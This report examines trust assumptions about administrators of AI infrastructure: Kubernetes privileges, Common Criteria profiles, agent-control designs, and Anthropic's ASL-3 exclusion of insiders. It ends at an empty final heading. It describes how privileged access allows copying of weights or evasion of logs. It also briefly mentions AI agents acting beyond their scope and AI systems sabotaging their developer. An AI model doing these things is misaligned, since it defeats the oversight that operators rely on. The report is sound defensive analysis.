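# Trust assumptions about operators with privileged access to AI infrastructure

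## Operators, privileged access and threat models

A trust assumption is something a security design takes to be true about a person, organisation or component but does not enforce. Every computer system relies on some. In AI infrastructure, the important ones concern operators, the people, organisations and programs that run the machines and services an AI model depends on. A business that builds a product on a model's API is a customer, not an operator. An administrator is an operator whose account can change a system's configuration or change who may use it. Administrators have privileged access, which is permission to do things ordinary users cannot, such as changing permissions, reading a machine's memory or replacing its software.

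Somebody has to hold privileged access to AI infrastructure, because machines break and software needs updates. A threat model specifies what a system protects, which attackers it protects against, and which it leaves out. Administrators are often left out. Haley, Laney and colleagues (2005), in *Using trust assumptions with security requirements*, point out that analysts make assumptions about human components as well as technical ones, and that these assumptions affect the scope of the analysis whether or not anyone writes them down. An analyst who assumes that the administrators are honest has no reason to work out what a dishonest one could do.

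### An example deployment

A company that serves a language model to paying customers from machines it rents from a cloud provider has two assets worth stealing. One is the model weights, the numbers learned in training, which are enough to run or copy the model. The other is the prompts customers send over the internet, which may contain anything from medical histories to unpublished accounts. *RealmEye* (2026), a paper on monitoring protected virtual machines, starts from the same two assets.

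The deployment has six layers with different administrators. The table assumes ordinary hardware, with no special protection against the machine's owner.

| Layer | Who administers it | Read prompts | Copy weights | Change software | Switch off logging | Stop the service |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building and hardware | Provider's data-centre staff; hardware makers, through firmware | With special equipment or altered firmware | With special equipment or altered firmware | Firmware | With altered firmware | Yes |
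| Hypervisor | Provider's engineers | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, inside the rented machine | Yes |
| Control plane | Company's platform engineers | Yes, by changing what runs | Yes, by changing what runs | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Model server | Company's machine-learning engineers | Yes | Yes | Yes | On that machine | Yes |
| Keys | Company's security team | Stored copies, after one extra step | Stored copies, after one extra step | No | No | Yes, by disabling a key |
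| Logs | Company's security or operations team | Any prompts that the logs contain | No | No | Yes | No |

At the lowest layer of the infrastructure, a technician with physical access can unplug a server or steal a disk. An encrypted disk is useless without its key, and reading live memory takes equipment and skill. Firmware, the software built into chips and circuit boards, is more worrying because it starts before everything else, and whoever replaces it can undermine every layer above. Reshetova and Bilbao explain in *Confidential Computing in Linux for x86 virtualization* that the usual threat model for the Linux operating system assumes the hardware, firmware and bootloader can be trusted.

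The hypervisor is a program that divides one physical machine, the host, into several virtual machines, the guests, which the provider can rent to different customers. The company sees only its guest. The provider's engineers work on the host, which has traditionally had unlimited access to guest data. An engineer there can read prompts and weights out of memory without logging in to anything the company controls. The host also loads the guest's firmware and operating system at startup, and it can give the guest a false time or random numbers that the host has chosen. Reshetova and Bilbao list both as attacks. A machine with predictable random numbers generates predictable encryption keys.

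The control plane sits above the hypervisor and consists of the services that configure, start, stop and grant access to the machines doing the work. In this example it is Kubernetes, open-source software for running programs across a group of machines (a cluster). Kubernetes keeps its records, including secrets and access rules, in a database named etcd. According to Kubernetes' *Securing a Cluster*, write access to etcd is equivalent to root (unrestricted control) over the entire cluster, and read access can be used to gain root fairly quickly. The database has no widely accepted way to give different clients different permissions. A separate page of the Kubernetes documentation warns that any client certificate etcd accepts can therefore give full access to the database, typically including certificates meant only for health checks.

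A list of administrators drawn from the staff directory will therefore be too short. It also has to include the monitoring tool with the health-check certificate and any security product that requested permission to view all the cluster's secrets, since the Kubernetes documentation describes anyone with that permission as effectively a cluster administrator. Even narrow permissions can allow more than their names suggest. For example, a user who is not allowed to start a program directly can still start it if they are allowed to create a "deployment", which starts programs on the user's behalf.

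The model server is the program that loads the weights into memory and turns prompts into answers. On ordinary hardware, the weights and prompts are readable in memory because the computation needs them. *RealmEye* describes how an intruder who breaks into such a machine can install a rootkit (software that modifies the operating system to conceal itself), copy the weights, tamper with the model's results, and hide the activity by intercepting programs' calls to the operating system. An engineer with root access can do the same without breaking in.

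A company that encrypts its model weights and keeps the key in a key management service can separate the people who manage the key from those who can decrypt with it, but the separation is weak. In AWS's *Default key policy*, the policy that Amazon's cloud console proposes for a new key, "key administrators" can manage the key but only "key users" can decrypt with it. AWS warns on the same page that key administrators can rewrite the policy to give themselves that permission, though they would still need to obtain the encrypted file, and the policy change may show up in a log. The default policy also grants permissions by prefix, so when AWS adds a new operation whose name begins with, say, "Update" or "Disable", every key administrator gets permission to use it without anyone at the company having approved it.

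A company would discover misuse of privileged access through its logs. The Kubernetes documentation recommends enabling audit logging and archiving the file on a secure server. This helps against administrators only if someone else runs that server, since an engineer who controls both the cluster and the log server can delete the record of their own actions. *LLM in the Middle* (2025), a review of threats to systems built on language models, lists missing logs as a separate threat because they let an adversary act undetected. Logs that contain the text of prompts also create a risk, because they are a second copy of customers' data that a second set of people can read.

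### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

Security engineers usually split protection into three properties. Confidentiality means only people with permission can read the data. Integrity means nobody alters data, software or results without permission. Availability means the service works when people need it. In practice, a system can have one of these properties without the others, and the company may have to trust different parties for each.

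Under the default policy, the key administrator cannot read the weights but can disable the key or schedule its deletion. A model server that is already running would continue, since it has the weights in memory, but its next restart would fail. The administrator therefore threatens availability immediately, and confidentiality only after changing the policy. The person who runs the log server could stop it without necessarily interrupting service for any customer, but the integrity of the company's record of events depends on that server.

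Some processors offer a trusted execution environment, a hardware-isolated area designed to stop even the machine's administrator from reading or altering its memory. They also provide attestation, which is signed evidence from the hardware of what software it loaded. With these, a threat model can treat the cloud provider's host as an attacker on confidentiality and integrity. Reshetova and Bilbao describe such a model but exclude denial of service. The host controls the guest's processor time, memory and network bandwidth and can withdraw them at any moment, which encryption can't prevent.

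A design can trust an operator in some respects and not in others. *Your Inference Request Will Become a Black Box* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to run a language model in the cloud without the provider seeing the prompts or the answers. It assumes the provider is "honest-but-curious", meaning that it follows the agreed procedure but tries to learn what it can from the data that passes through. The provider is therefore trusted for the integrity of the computation but not for the confidentiality of prompts. It is also trusted for availability, because the design excludes denial of service. The customer is likewise assumed to follow the procedure while trying to work out the provider's weights. The threat model excludes fully malicious providers, physical attacks, supply-chain compromises and leaks through side channels such as timing.

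Huang and colleagues justify assuming honesty on economic grounds. They argue that a cloud business depends on its customers' trust, which any detected tampering would destroy. This is a sensible argument about a firm, but it covers only tampering that somebody would detect. It also relies on the company's interests, which an individual engineer with host access may not share because of a grudge, a debt or a second employer. These gaps don't make the threat model a bad one, and readers can find them only because it is unusually explicit.

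### What "trusted" means

In computer security, calling an administrator trusted is closer to a warning than to the compliment it would be in ordinary English. Gollmann's *Why Trust is Bad for Security* (2006) describes trusted components as "those that can hurt you". The US Department of Defense's 1985 evaluation criteria defined the trusted computing base as all the protection mechanisms in a computer system, including hardware, firmware and software, that together enforce a security policy. *Trusted computing base (TCB)*, a glossary entry from the US standards institute NIST, uses almost the same words. If any part of that base fails, an attacker may be able to break the policy.

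By that test, people belong on the list too. The 1985 definition covers only machinery, but an administrator who can replace the machinery can also break the policy. This report therefore uses "trusted computing base" in a wider sense, to mean all the components and parties whose failure can break a given security property. The base depends on the property, so the one for the confidentiality of prompts differs from the one for availability.

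Gollmann recounts that in the 1980s, security engineers called a component "trustworthy" if there was evidence that it would not fail, and "trusted" if everyone had to rely on it regardless. Later usage blurred the two. An industry group's 2004 glossary defined "roots of trust" as components that must always behave as expected because nobody can detect their misbehaviour, then described them as a basis for judging a platform's trustworthiness. Programmers also began using "trusted code" for code that runs with many privileges, a label that indicates how much damage a flaw could do but not how likely a flaw is. Gollmann preferred to avoid the word "trust" where possible. It is still in use, so it is safest to read "trusted administrator" as meaning an administrator who could break the system.

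Removing a party from the trusted computing base does not imply that it is malicious, a point Reshetova and Bilbao make about treating the host as a possible attacker. The host runs a lot of software, any of which an outsider might attack, and a guest is safer the less of it the guest relies on. The newer threat model does change which bugs count as vulnerabilities. If the guest's operating system mishandles a malformed value from the host in a way that would let the host take control, that is a security hole under the newer model, but it hardly matters under the older one because the host can already read everything.

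### Insiders, thieves and programs

*Defining Insider Threats*, from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), defines an insider as any person who has or had authorised access to, or knowledge of, an organisation's resources. This includes nearly everybody at a company, as well as a former engineer whose account nobody closed. *I'm Sorry Dave* (Martin and Mercer, 2025) uses a narrower definition, in which an insider is a person who betrays trust by behaving in potentially harmful ways. It notes that the UK's personnel-security authority moved from a similarly narrow definition to a broad one in 2023. The broad sense suits infrastructure better, because what an account can do does not depend on its holder's intentions. An insider, then, is someone or something with authorised access to an organisation's systems, and most insiders are harmless.

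A hostile insider deliberately misuses privileged access. CISA gives personal gain and grievance as the motives, and also describes collusion, in which insiders work with someone outside the organization. Martin and Mercer think the insiders with the greatest potential for harm are those recruited and directed by a capable outside group, such as a foreign intelligence service. For the example company, the hostile insider might be a platform engineer who copies the weights for a competitor, or an engineer at the cloud provider whom the company has never met and cannot vet.

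Careless insiders do not intend harm. CISA distinguishes negligence, where a person knows a rule and ignores it, such as by repeatedly dismissing notices about security updates, from accidents, such as sending a sensitive file to the wrong address. In the example deployment, carelessness often takes the form of an overly broad permission that causes no immediate harm, such as the monitoring tool's certificate, which gives access to all of etcd.

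An outsider with stolen credentials may then use that certificate. CISA's definition of an insider does not cover this person, and its list of insider types has no entry for the case. But the software does not distinguish between the two, and anyone who can read the right private key file can obtain cluster-administrator rights, according to the Kubernetes documentation. *LLM in the Middle* accordingly groups an insider with an outsider who has a developer's credentials in its list of who could manipulate a company's private data in the cloud. Morey Haber of BeyondTrust, a security vendor, makes "compromised" a category of insider incident alongside malicious and negligent, and says that many ransomware campaigns now begin this way, according to SecureWorld's *Insider Threat Guide Puts AI Manipulation, Machine Identities on Radar*.

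Treating a credential thief and a hostile employee as the same threat works for estimating damage, but it is misleading when choosing how to prevent it. Background checks on staff don't stop a thief. Short-lived credentials, which Kubernetes recommends, give a thief less time to use what he stole, but they barely hinder an employee who is regularly issued new ones.

Programs have long held powerful accounts too. A newer kind of account holder is the AI agent, an AI model connected to tools so that its outputs become actions. If the company gave an agent a platform engineer's account so that it could restart failed servers and install updates overnight, the agent would have every power in the control-plane row of the table. In *Analyzing AI Application Threat Models*, a post for the security consultancy NCC Group, nccdavid (2024) argued that a language model can appear in a threat model as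 an asset, a control or a threat actor. Martin and Mercer find that their definition of an insider still works for AI if "entity" replaces "person". The division into hostile, careless and stolen fits less well. As Haber observes in the SecureWorld article, an agent with broad permissions can expose data or act beyond its intended scope without any human intending it.

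## How security designs state that administrators are trusted

Some of the most explicit statements of trust in administrators come from Common Criteria, an international standard (ISO/IEC 15408) under which independent laboratories evaluate security products. A vendor who wants a certificate writes a security target, which specifies what the product protects, which threats it counters and in what configuration. The evaluation laboratory atsec (2024) describes the security target as the basis for agreement between developer and evaluator on what the evaluation covers. Government agencies and industry groups also publish protection profiles, which are templates that vendors can follow when writing security targets for a type of product, such as operating systems or network devices.

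A protection profile starts with the threats the product should withstand and assumptions about where it will run. Its objectives follow from these. Objectives for the product lead to technical requirements, which the laboratory checks, while the customer is responsible for meeting objectives for the environment.

### How an assumption becomes the customer's job

Common Criteria's *collaborative Protection Profile for Network Devices* (2023) has an assumption named A.TRUSTED_ADMINISTRATOR. Common Criteria's *collaborative Protection Profile for Dedicated Security Component* (2020) is short, and the steps that such an assumption goes through are easy to follow in it. It is an unfinished template, with "QQQQ" where the product's name should go, and its assumptions concern an operating system despite its title. No vendor could certify a product against it as it stands.

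The Protection Profile for General Purpose Operating Systems, a template of security requirements, assumes that the administrator is "not careless, willfully negligent or hostile" and follows the organisation's security policy. It lists four threats: an attacker who alters network traffic, an attacker who eavesdrops on it, a compromised application that sends the operating system malformed input, and someone with brief physical access to the device. The list omits administrators because the profile already assumes they are not dangerous. The profile then repeats the assumption, nearly word for word, as an objective for the environment, which makes the customer responsible for ensuring that it holds. This objective puts no technical requirement on the product, so the laboratory has nothing to test, and the operating system will carry out a hostile administrator's commands as readily as an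 honest one's.

A customer makes sure its administrators are trustworthy through measures such as hiring checks, training and supervision. Common Criteria's *Certificate Issuing and Management Components Protection Profile* (2011) treats background checks, security clearances, and the customer's policies and procedures as outside the product. According to the profile, version 3.1 of the standard does not require a profile to specify requirements for the surrounding computer systems.

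The 2011 profile includes a written rationale connecting each assumption to an objective. One assumption is that the customer will assign competent administrators. The matching objective is to assign competent administrators, and according to the rationale this "ensures" that the system's managers will be competent. The objective doesn't ensure this, because it only restates the assumption as an instruction.

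The working template assumes more about administrators than about ordinary users. It assumes that users are not wilfully negligent or hostile, though they may be careless. Because malicious software could act as the user, the template still applies requirements that confine malicious programs. It makes no such allowance for malicious software acting as an administrator. On some systems an ordinary user can temporarily gain an administrator's powers, and the template's definitions count that user as an administrator for as long as this lasts. Malicious software that waits until then would therefore move from a case the template covers to one its assumption excludes.

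### The conditional form of the guarantee

What a customer gets from a successful evaluation is a conditional statement. Let A₁ to Aₙ be the assumptions and P the property the customer cares about, such as the confidentiality of stored passwords. The evaluation gives grounds for believing:

(A₁ and A₂ and … and Aₙ) → P

atsec makes the same point in words when it explains that a security target makes assumptions about the environment "in which the evaluation is valid". The customer has to supply the left-hand side. If one assumption is false, the conditional can still be true, and P may even hold by luck, but the certificate no longer gives any reason to believe it. A customer whose administrator copies the password file can't complain that the certificate was wrong.

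A security evaluation that assumes trusted administrators makes no claim about what the product protects when an administrator is hostile. An engineer can estimate how much easier a shorter password makes an attack, but the evaluation gives no basis for estimating the effect of a hostile administrator. Some of the product's protections probably never depended on the administrator, but identifying them would take a new analysis with a different threat model, which the customer would have to pay for or do without.

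The assumption is also less likely to hold as an organisation grows, because it covers every administrator. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a company has 20 administrators, and each independently has a 99% chance of being neither careless nor hostile over the life of the product. The chance that the assumption holds for all 20 is 0.99²⁰, or about 82%. The count should also include everyone who has an administrator's powers without the title, such as whoever runs the company's monitoring tool. The customer has to keep the assumption true after the evaluation ends, for as long as the product is in use.

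### A profile that lists administrators as a threat

Designers can also list administrators as a threat instead of assuming they are trustworthy, as Common Criteria's certificate-issuing profile does. A digital certificate is a signed statement that a cryptographic key belongs to a particular person, organisation or machine. Software that receives a certificate relies on the issuer's signature, so anyone who can make the issuing system sign a false one can impersonate somebody else. NIST and the US National Security Agency developed the profile's original version with help from vendors, and the 2011 edition keeps most of its functional requirements.

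One of the threats is that administrators or other staff "maliciously modify the system's configuration to allow security violations to occur". Because the profile lists this as a threat, it must also explain what counters it, and it gives fourteen objectives. A few, such as good manuals, only help against honest mistakes. Others become requirements that a laboratory can test.

The basic requirement is to split the work into at least three roles. An administrator manages accounts, generates keys and configures the audit log. An officer issues and revokes certificates. An auditor maintains the log. The table shows how the requirements apply to five attacks a hostile administrator might try, and the risk that remains in each case.

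| Hostile action | Requirement on the product | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Issue a false certificate | Only officers can approve a certificate's contents or configure software that approves them automatically | A hostile officer |
| Copy the system's private keys | Export needs two administrators, or one administrator and someone in another role | Two people acting together |
| Alter the log | The product detects unauthorised changes and periodically signs the log, with each signature also covering the previous one | Administrators choose how often the product signs |
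| Change what the product logs | The product logs the change | The change still takes effect, and someone has to notice it |
| Fill the log so that later actions leave no trace | The product blocks every loggable action except the auditor's until there is space | The service stops |

Without the rule about automatic approval, an administrator who wasn't allowed to approve certificates could still configure the approval software to approve all of them. The Kubernetes permission to create a "deployment" leaves a similar gap.

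The requirements don't remove the need for trust, and the profile claims only "some protection" against malicious authorised users. Much of that protection is detection after the fact, which depends on auditors reading the logs. The profile assumes that they do, and that the hardware is physically protected. The product may also run on a general-purpose operating system that keeps the audit log and checks who is logging in. Anyone with unrestricted control of that operating system has control at a lower level than the three roles, and the profile deals with this mostly by assuming that the customer chose a suitable operating system.

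The administrator also still controls configuration, except for the parts assigned to other roles. An administrator can therefore still do much of what the threat describes, though the product should record it in a log that someone else maintains. This is a large improvement on the working template, where the log exists to help administrators discover "unintentional issues" with the system's configuration and operation. That objective does not require the log to monitor the administrators themselves.

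### Trust lists for AI agents

Designs for AI agent controls have started to include trust assumptions too, usually as lists. *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (Errico, 2026) specifies a system that checks each of an agent's actions before it takes effect. It treats as untrusted the AI model and its outputs, the software that connects the model to its tools, the agent's memory, and everything the agent reads, including users' requests. It treats as trusted the AARM system itself, cryptography and key management, the stored policies and the process of writing them, and the underlying operating system, network and hardware. As in Common Criteria, the guarantees are conditional on these assumptions, and Errico writes that a compromise of the AARM system would undermine all the guarantees.

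AARM also treats tools and human approvers as partially trusted. It can control which tool an agent calls and with what parameters, but not what the tool then does. It can send a risky action to a designated approver, but it can't stop someone from deceiving or coercing that person. If that happens, the actions sent to the approver lose their protection, but the failure is more limited than that of a fully trusted component because actions on the forbidden list, such as deleting a production database, stay blocked.

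Errico's design places more trust in the people who can do more damage. Approvers, who decide on one action at a time, are partially trusted. The people who write the policies are part of a fully trusted "process", although one of them could delete the rule that protects the production database and affect every agent at once. Errico may have had no alternative, since some set of rules has to be the starting point. But his lists don't mention policy writers or administrators as people, so a reader could think that the only humans in the design are users and approvers.

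Podala Narasimha (2026), in *Containing the Autonomous Operator*, considers agents that run Kubernetes clusters, which is closer to the example of an agent with a platform engineer's account. He trusts the Kubernetes control plane, the operating-system kernel and the software that runs containers on each machine, the policy engines, the gateway between the agent and its tools, and the identity provider, which confirms who is making a request. He doesn't trust the model, the agent process, the content it retrieves or the code it generates. His threat model assumes that an attacker who gets malicious instructions to the agent controls which tools it calls and every argument it supplies. This assumption is demanding to design against, but it is a good one because the cluster's safety then can't depend on the model recognizing malicious instructions.

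Podala Narasimha lists administrators neither among the trusted components nor among the adversaries. The only insider among the adversaries is a low-privilege user who tries to get the agent to do something the user isn't allowed to do. But trusting the control plane means trusting everyone who can rewrite it, including anyone with write access to its database. Some rules apply both at the gateway and at the cluster's own interface, so that one misconfiguration shouldn't be enough to cause harm. A hostile administrator with access to both could change both. The paper reports no measurements, so even its claim about protection against mistakes rests only on reasoning from the design.

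*RuralShield* (Ullah and Ahmed, 2026) describes a cloud system for small healthcare providers in which a language model assesses security alerts and a human approves any action to contain a threat. Its threat model is more direct about the account that installs the system, which it calls the "deployment identity". It trusts that account and Amazon's control plane to establish the configuration. It also trusts the programs that carry out approved actions, though the paper warns that a compromised one could go beyond the approved workflow. This is a lot of trust, but it is stated explicitly, so the reader can ask who holds the deployment account.

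### The case for leaving administrators out

The best reason for excluding administrators from a threat model is that somebody has to configure the system. Even if a second person must approve each change, somebody has to set up that rule and choose the approver, and that person could deliberately do it badly. Common Criteria's certificate-issuing profile has the same problem, since it reserves most configuration for administrators.

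The argument shows that some group of people must be able to change anything, but not that one person must be able to do so alone or at any time. An organisation sets up a system once and can do so with witnesses. Running the system afterwards takes years and can involve dozens of people, most of whom don't need the power to rewrite the rules. The assumption that administrators are trusted is therefore much easier to avoid once the system is running than during setup, when it is hard to avoid.

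A related argument is that some products can't resist their administrator. The administrator of a single machine's operating system can replace it, so a profile that listed defences against that person would include claims the product can't meet. A narrow claim that a laboratory can check is more useful than a broad, untestable one. This argument seems right for a single machine but is less convincing for a deployment spread over separately managed systems, because there the designer can decide whether the person who controls the servers also controls the keys and the log.

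The need for recovery is another reason to trust administrators. Keys get lost, employees leave without handing over passwords, and updates fail. An administrator with unlimited access can fix these problems, whereas a system that blocks its administrators may also lock out its owner. The certificate-issuing profile partly addresses this. Some issuing systems keep copies of users' private keys so that users can recover encrypted data, and under the profile an officer can have one of these copies decrypted only if a second person agrees. The product must not be able to decrypt signing keys at all, which makes sense because a user who loses one can usually get a new one without losing data. So recovery doesn't require one all-powerful account, but it does require a second person to be available.

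The rule for a full log also puts availability at risk, because anyone who can generate enough log entries can halt the issuing system. A hospital or a company serving a model to paying customers might reasonably prefer a gap in its records to an outage. A designer who wants both complete records and continuous service has to pay for more storage and for someone to monitor it.

The working template assumes that administrators are neither hostile nor careless, but the argument from necessity doesn't justify ruling out carelessness. Even an honest administrator can't promise never to make a mistake. The assumption also conflicts with the template's objective of helping administrators find unintentional problems in the configuration. The certificate-issuing profile handles this better by listing administrators' errors and omissions as threats. A designer who lacks the resources to defend against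 a hostile administrator could still require a confirmation step, a backup or a second review of dangerous changes to help protect against mistakes.

Cost is the most common-sense objection, and its force depends on the organisation. If nobody may hold two roles, the certificate-issuing profile needs at least three people. Ullah and Ahmed point out that small and rural healthcare providers have limited specialist capacity, and a clinic with one part-time technician can't have a separate administrator, officer and auditor. The honest course for that clinic is probably to state in writing that it trusts the technician. But the profile is intended to suit settings where the risks and consequences of disclosing or corrupting data are only "moderate to low". A company with many engineers and model weights worth stealing would have trouble arguing that it can't afford precautions considered reasonable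 at that level of risk, although Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard also excludes some insiders from the threats it covers.

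## Anthropic's ASL-3 standard and the exclusion of insiders

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), which took effect on 14 May 2025, sets out the precautions the company will take as its Claude models become more dangerous. It groups these precautions into AI Safety Level (ASL) standards, and the ASL-3 Security Standard deals with the theft of model weights. Someone who steals the weights can run the model without Anthropic's filters and monitoring.

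The ASL-3 standard applies to a model that can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons, or that can do all the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic.

### Who counts as a sophisticated insider

Under ASL-3, Anthropic commits to being "highly protected" against most attempts to steal model weights. The standard covers hacktivists, criminal hacker groups, organised cybercrime, terrorist organisations, corporate espionage teams, internal employees, and state-sponsored programs that use broad, untargeted techniques. It excludes state programs that target Anthropic specifically, for example by compromising an insider, and about ten non-state groups with state-level resources and the skill to build new attacks from unknown software flaws. Anthropic excludes these groups because further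 testing should confirm that the model would not meaningfully increase their ability to do harm.

Footnote 11, attached to the words "internal employees", narrows the promise considerably. Anthropic commits to robust controls against "basic insider risk" but puts sophisticated and state-compromised insiders out of scope. A basic insider has neither persistent nor time-limited access to systems that process model weights. A sophisticated insider has persistent access or can request time-limited access.

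Sophistication in this sense depends on access, not skill. A new hire who can barely use a command line is a sophisticated insider if he has standing access to the model servers, and an expert hacker on the sales team without that access is a basic insider. The two definitions also overlap, as the table shows.

| Employee's access to systems that process weights | Category under footnote 11 | Within ASL-3? |
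|---|---|---|
| None, and cannot request any | Basic | Yes |
| None now, but can request time-limited access | Fits both definitions | Unclear |
| Time-limited access now | Sophisticated, assuming the employee got it by request | No |
| Persistent access | Sophisticated | No |
| Any level, if compromised by a state | State-compromised | No |

Anthropic presumably means to exclude the employees in the second row, because otherwise the words about requesting access would have no effect. That row could include many employees. In October 2024, Anthropic described plans to replace persistent, high-privilege access to weights with temporary access, according to the policy's version history (Anthropic, 2026). This is good practice, but it moves engineers from the fourth row to the second and third, and the footnote treats all three groups much the same.

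In the example deployment from the start of this report, the excluded group would include the machine-learning engineers and probably the platform engineers, all of whom can copy the weights. The employees who remain in scope would first have to break into something or borrow a colleague's access.

Anthropic accepts the risk that one of the excluded employees is dishonest, whereas the Common Criteria template for operating systems assumes that administrators are honest. The justification for the exclusion therefore depends on how much harm a theft would do, and evidence of careful hiring would not be enough.

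### Anthropic's reason for the change

Before May 2025, the policy excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the ASL-3 standard. In version 2.2, Anthropic made what it describes as a minor revision to a footnote, which extended the exclusion to insiders working for a state regardless of their sophistication, and to employees who have access to weight-processing systems but no connection to any state. As of 14 May, the standard no longer covered, for example, an engineer with such access who wants to sell the weights to a competitor.

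The changelog gives a separate reason for each of the two capabilities. For CBRN weapons, Anthropic worries that large numbers of users could get access to an unguarded model. It thinks a universal jailbreak, a technique that reliably defeats a model's safeguards, is more likely to cause this than theft, and that the relatively few employees who might be able to steal the model don't change the risk much. For automated AI research, it worries that an AI system could sabotage the company from within, which doesn't require anyone to steal weights.

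The CBRN argument holds best for a thief who keeps the weights private or sells them to one discreet buyer. But a single employee can publish the weights for anyone to use, and Anthropic can't then withdraw them, whereas it can patch its own service after someone finds a jailbreak. The argument about AI research is also weak, because it covers only what the model might do at Anthropic and leaves out what a thief might do with a copy.

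Anthropic still has defences against groups that the standard excludes. When it announced its ASL-3 protections, it reported more than 100 security controls, including a rule that two people must authorise access to weights. It also promised further work on "more sophisticated insider threats". Its 2024 plans included an insider threat programme, files of fake weights to catch intruders, and security tests that simulate an insider. But Anthropic hasn't committed to any particular result against the excluded employees, so outsiders can't hold it to one.

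One of the controls, a limit on outgoing network traffic, may work as well against employees as against strangers. Weights are very large files, so a low enough limit makes copying them slow and gives the security team time to notice. In a hypothetical case, a terabyte of weights would take a little over nine days to transfer through a connection capped at 10 megabits per second. Anthropic called its version preliminary and said it expected to reach sufficiently low limits over time. The limit does not stop an employee who can change it or who carries the weights out on a disk.

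### Greenblatt's objection

Eight days after version 2.2 took effect, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and announced that ASL-3 protections were in place. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher at Redwood Research, objected the next day that Anthropic had quietly lowered its requirements at the last minute so it could meet them.

Greenblatt inferred a possible compliance problem from the timing of the change. Under the policy, Anthropic has to apply ASL-3 once it can't show that a model is safely below the thresholds. If the security it had ready for Opus 4 already met the old wording, Anthropic had little reason to change the wording that week. Greenblatt suspected that the security didn't meet it, in which case Anthropic might have been in breach for some time before 14 May.

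Greenblatt also offered innocent explanations. Anthropic might have met the old requirement with temporary measures that were too burdensome to keep up. A late security assessment might have found a weakness, which the company then covered with stopgaps until the revision. Or Anthropic might have decided only after changing the policy that Opus 4 needed ASL-3, though Greenblatt thought that would be bad in its own way, because it would leave just over a week between the decision and the release. The changelog cites threat models as the reason for the change but doesn't explain its timing. I think the timing shows that the old wording had become inconvenient, but it is weak evidence that Anthropic ever breached the old requirement.

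Greenblatt's argument about the size of the change was stronger. Anthropic had not published what fraction of its employees could access "systems that process model weights", or explained what the phrase covers. He guessed that those with access would include anyone able to work with the weights other than through a restricted, well-secured interface, which might be a large share of the technical staff at an AI company.

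If so, the exclusion also weakens protection against attackers who are still in scope. Criminal groups often get in by taking over an employee's account, so a company that doesn't aim to stop its own employees from stealing the weights may not stop these groups either. Greenblatt added that security-minded staff can judge a company's defences most easily by asking how they would steal the weights themselves. If theft by an employee no longer counts as a failure, staff can learn much less this way about whether the company is meeting its own standard.

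He disputed both of Anthropic's reasons. He argued that models are becoming more valuable, so people will steal them for purposes unrelated to weapons. A stolen model could then spread widely and become more dangerous as users learn to get more out of it. He also argued that a model that can replace an entry-level AI researcher could speed up the work of any rival who obtained it, including a less careful one.

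The standard also has to last a long time, because ASL-3 security applies from the first threshold until a model reaches the next one, where Anthropic would require protection against theft by states. For AI research, the next threshold is two years of average progress in one year. Anthropic estimates that effective training compute, a measure combining hardware and better methods, grew about 35-fold a year from 2018 to 2024. Two years of growth at that rate is 35², or 1,225-fold, which Anthropic rounds to 1,000-fold. Greenblatt argued that a model just short of this threshold would be enormously valuable to steal, and that the policy would still leave employees with access out of scope.

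He did not consider a lower level of security for Opus 4 very serious in itself, found the standard defensible for CBRN weapons, and thought other AI companies had made weaker commitments. He also acknowledged that strong protection against insiders is burdensome. It might require a randomly chosen colleague to inspect all the code an employee runs on the weights, or an office without an internet connection. His larger complaint was that outsiders have to take Anthropic's word that it complies. Under version 2.2, the chief executive and one other officer decide whether the safeguards meet the standard, and the yearly outside review checks whether the company followed its procedures, not whether they worked.

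### A theft by an employee

At least one employee is proven to have stolen AI secrets from a large developer. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer, of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of theft of trade secrets. Ding had copied confidential material about Google's AI chips and the software that runs its AI data centres, while pursuing technology ventures in China. He pasted the material into a notes application on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and, from 2022 into 2023, uploaded them to a personal account.

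The Ding case is evidence that employee theft is a real threat. Ding didn't need a new attack method or anyone else's password, and he continued for months at a company with far more security staff than most. He is also hard to classify under footnote 11. He stole documents, so his category would depend on whether he happened to have access to systems that process weights, which has little to do with how much damage he did.

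The Ding case is weaker evidence about the theft of weights. A few thousand pages of documents are small enough to get through almost any traffic limit, while a large model is not, and a rule requiring two people to approve access to weights wouldn't have applied to the files Ding took. The case also doesn't test Anthropic's claim that one more stolen copy would add little to the risk of a CBRN attack. It does show that commercial motives are enough to lead someone to steal, which supports Greenblatt's argument that people will want models for reasons unrelated to weapons.

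### How other standards treat insiders

Anthropic's policy cites *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report from the research organisation RAND, as guidance to follow where appropriate. The report defines five security levels by the strongest attacker each should withstand. Level 1 should withstand amateurs, and level 2 professionals making opportunistic attempts. Level 3 should withstand cybercrime syndicates and insiders. Level 4 should withstand standard operations by the most capable state agencies, and level 5 their top-priority operations.

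ASL-3 and RAND's level 3 are roughly comparable against outside criminals but differ on insiders. RAND makes reducing insider threats a key goal of level 3, while Anthropic excludes the insiders with the most access from ASL-3. A reader who assumed from the shared number that the two were equivalent would credit Anthropic with a promise it hasn't made. The difference doesn't prove that Anthropic chose badly, because RAND describes what it takes to stop a given attacker and leaves developers to decide which attackers they need to stop for a given model.

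The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework refers to RAND's security levels directly. It recommends security in line with level 2 for a model that could give significant help with CBRN weapons, and level 4 for one that could fully automate AI research at Google. By RAND's measure, the CBRN recommendation is less strict than ASL-3, because level 2 isn't designed to stop determined criminals or any insiders. The recommendation for automated research is stricter, and level 4 builds on the insider protections of level 3. Anthropic's treatment of insiders was therefore not unusually lax for CBRN risks, but it looks weak for models that can automate AI research.

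Companies that sign the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, commit to defining a security goal that specifies which threat actors their precautions should stop. Under the Code, that goal should include insider threats, and the suggested precautions include background checks on people who could gain access to unreleased weights. Signatories can still decide how capable an insider to plan for, so the Code doesn't plainly prohibit an exclusion like Anthropic's. But a company whose goal covered only employees without access would have difficulty explaining how it had addressed insider threats.

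### Whether a cloud provider's staff are insiders

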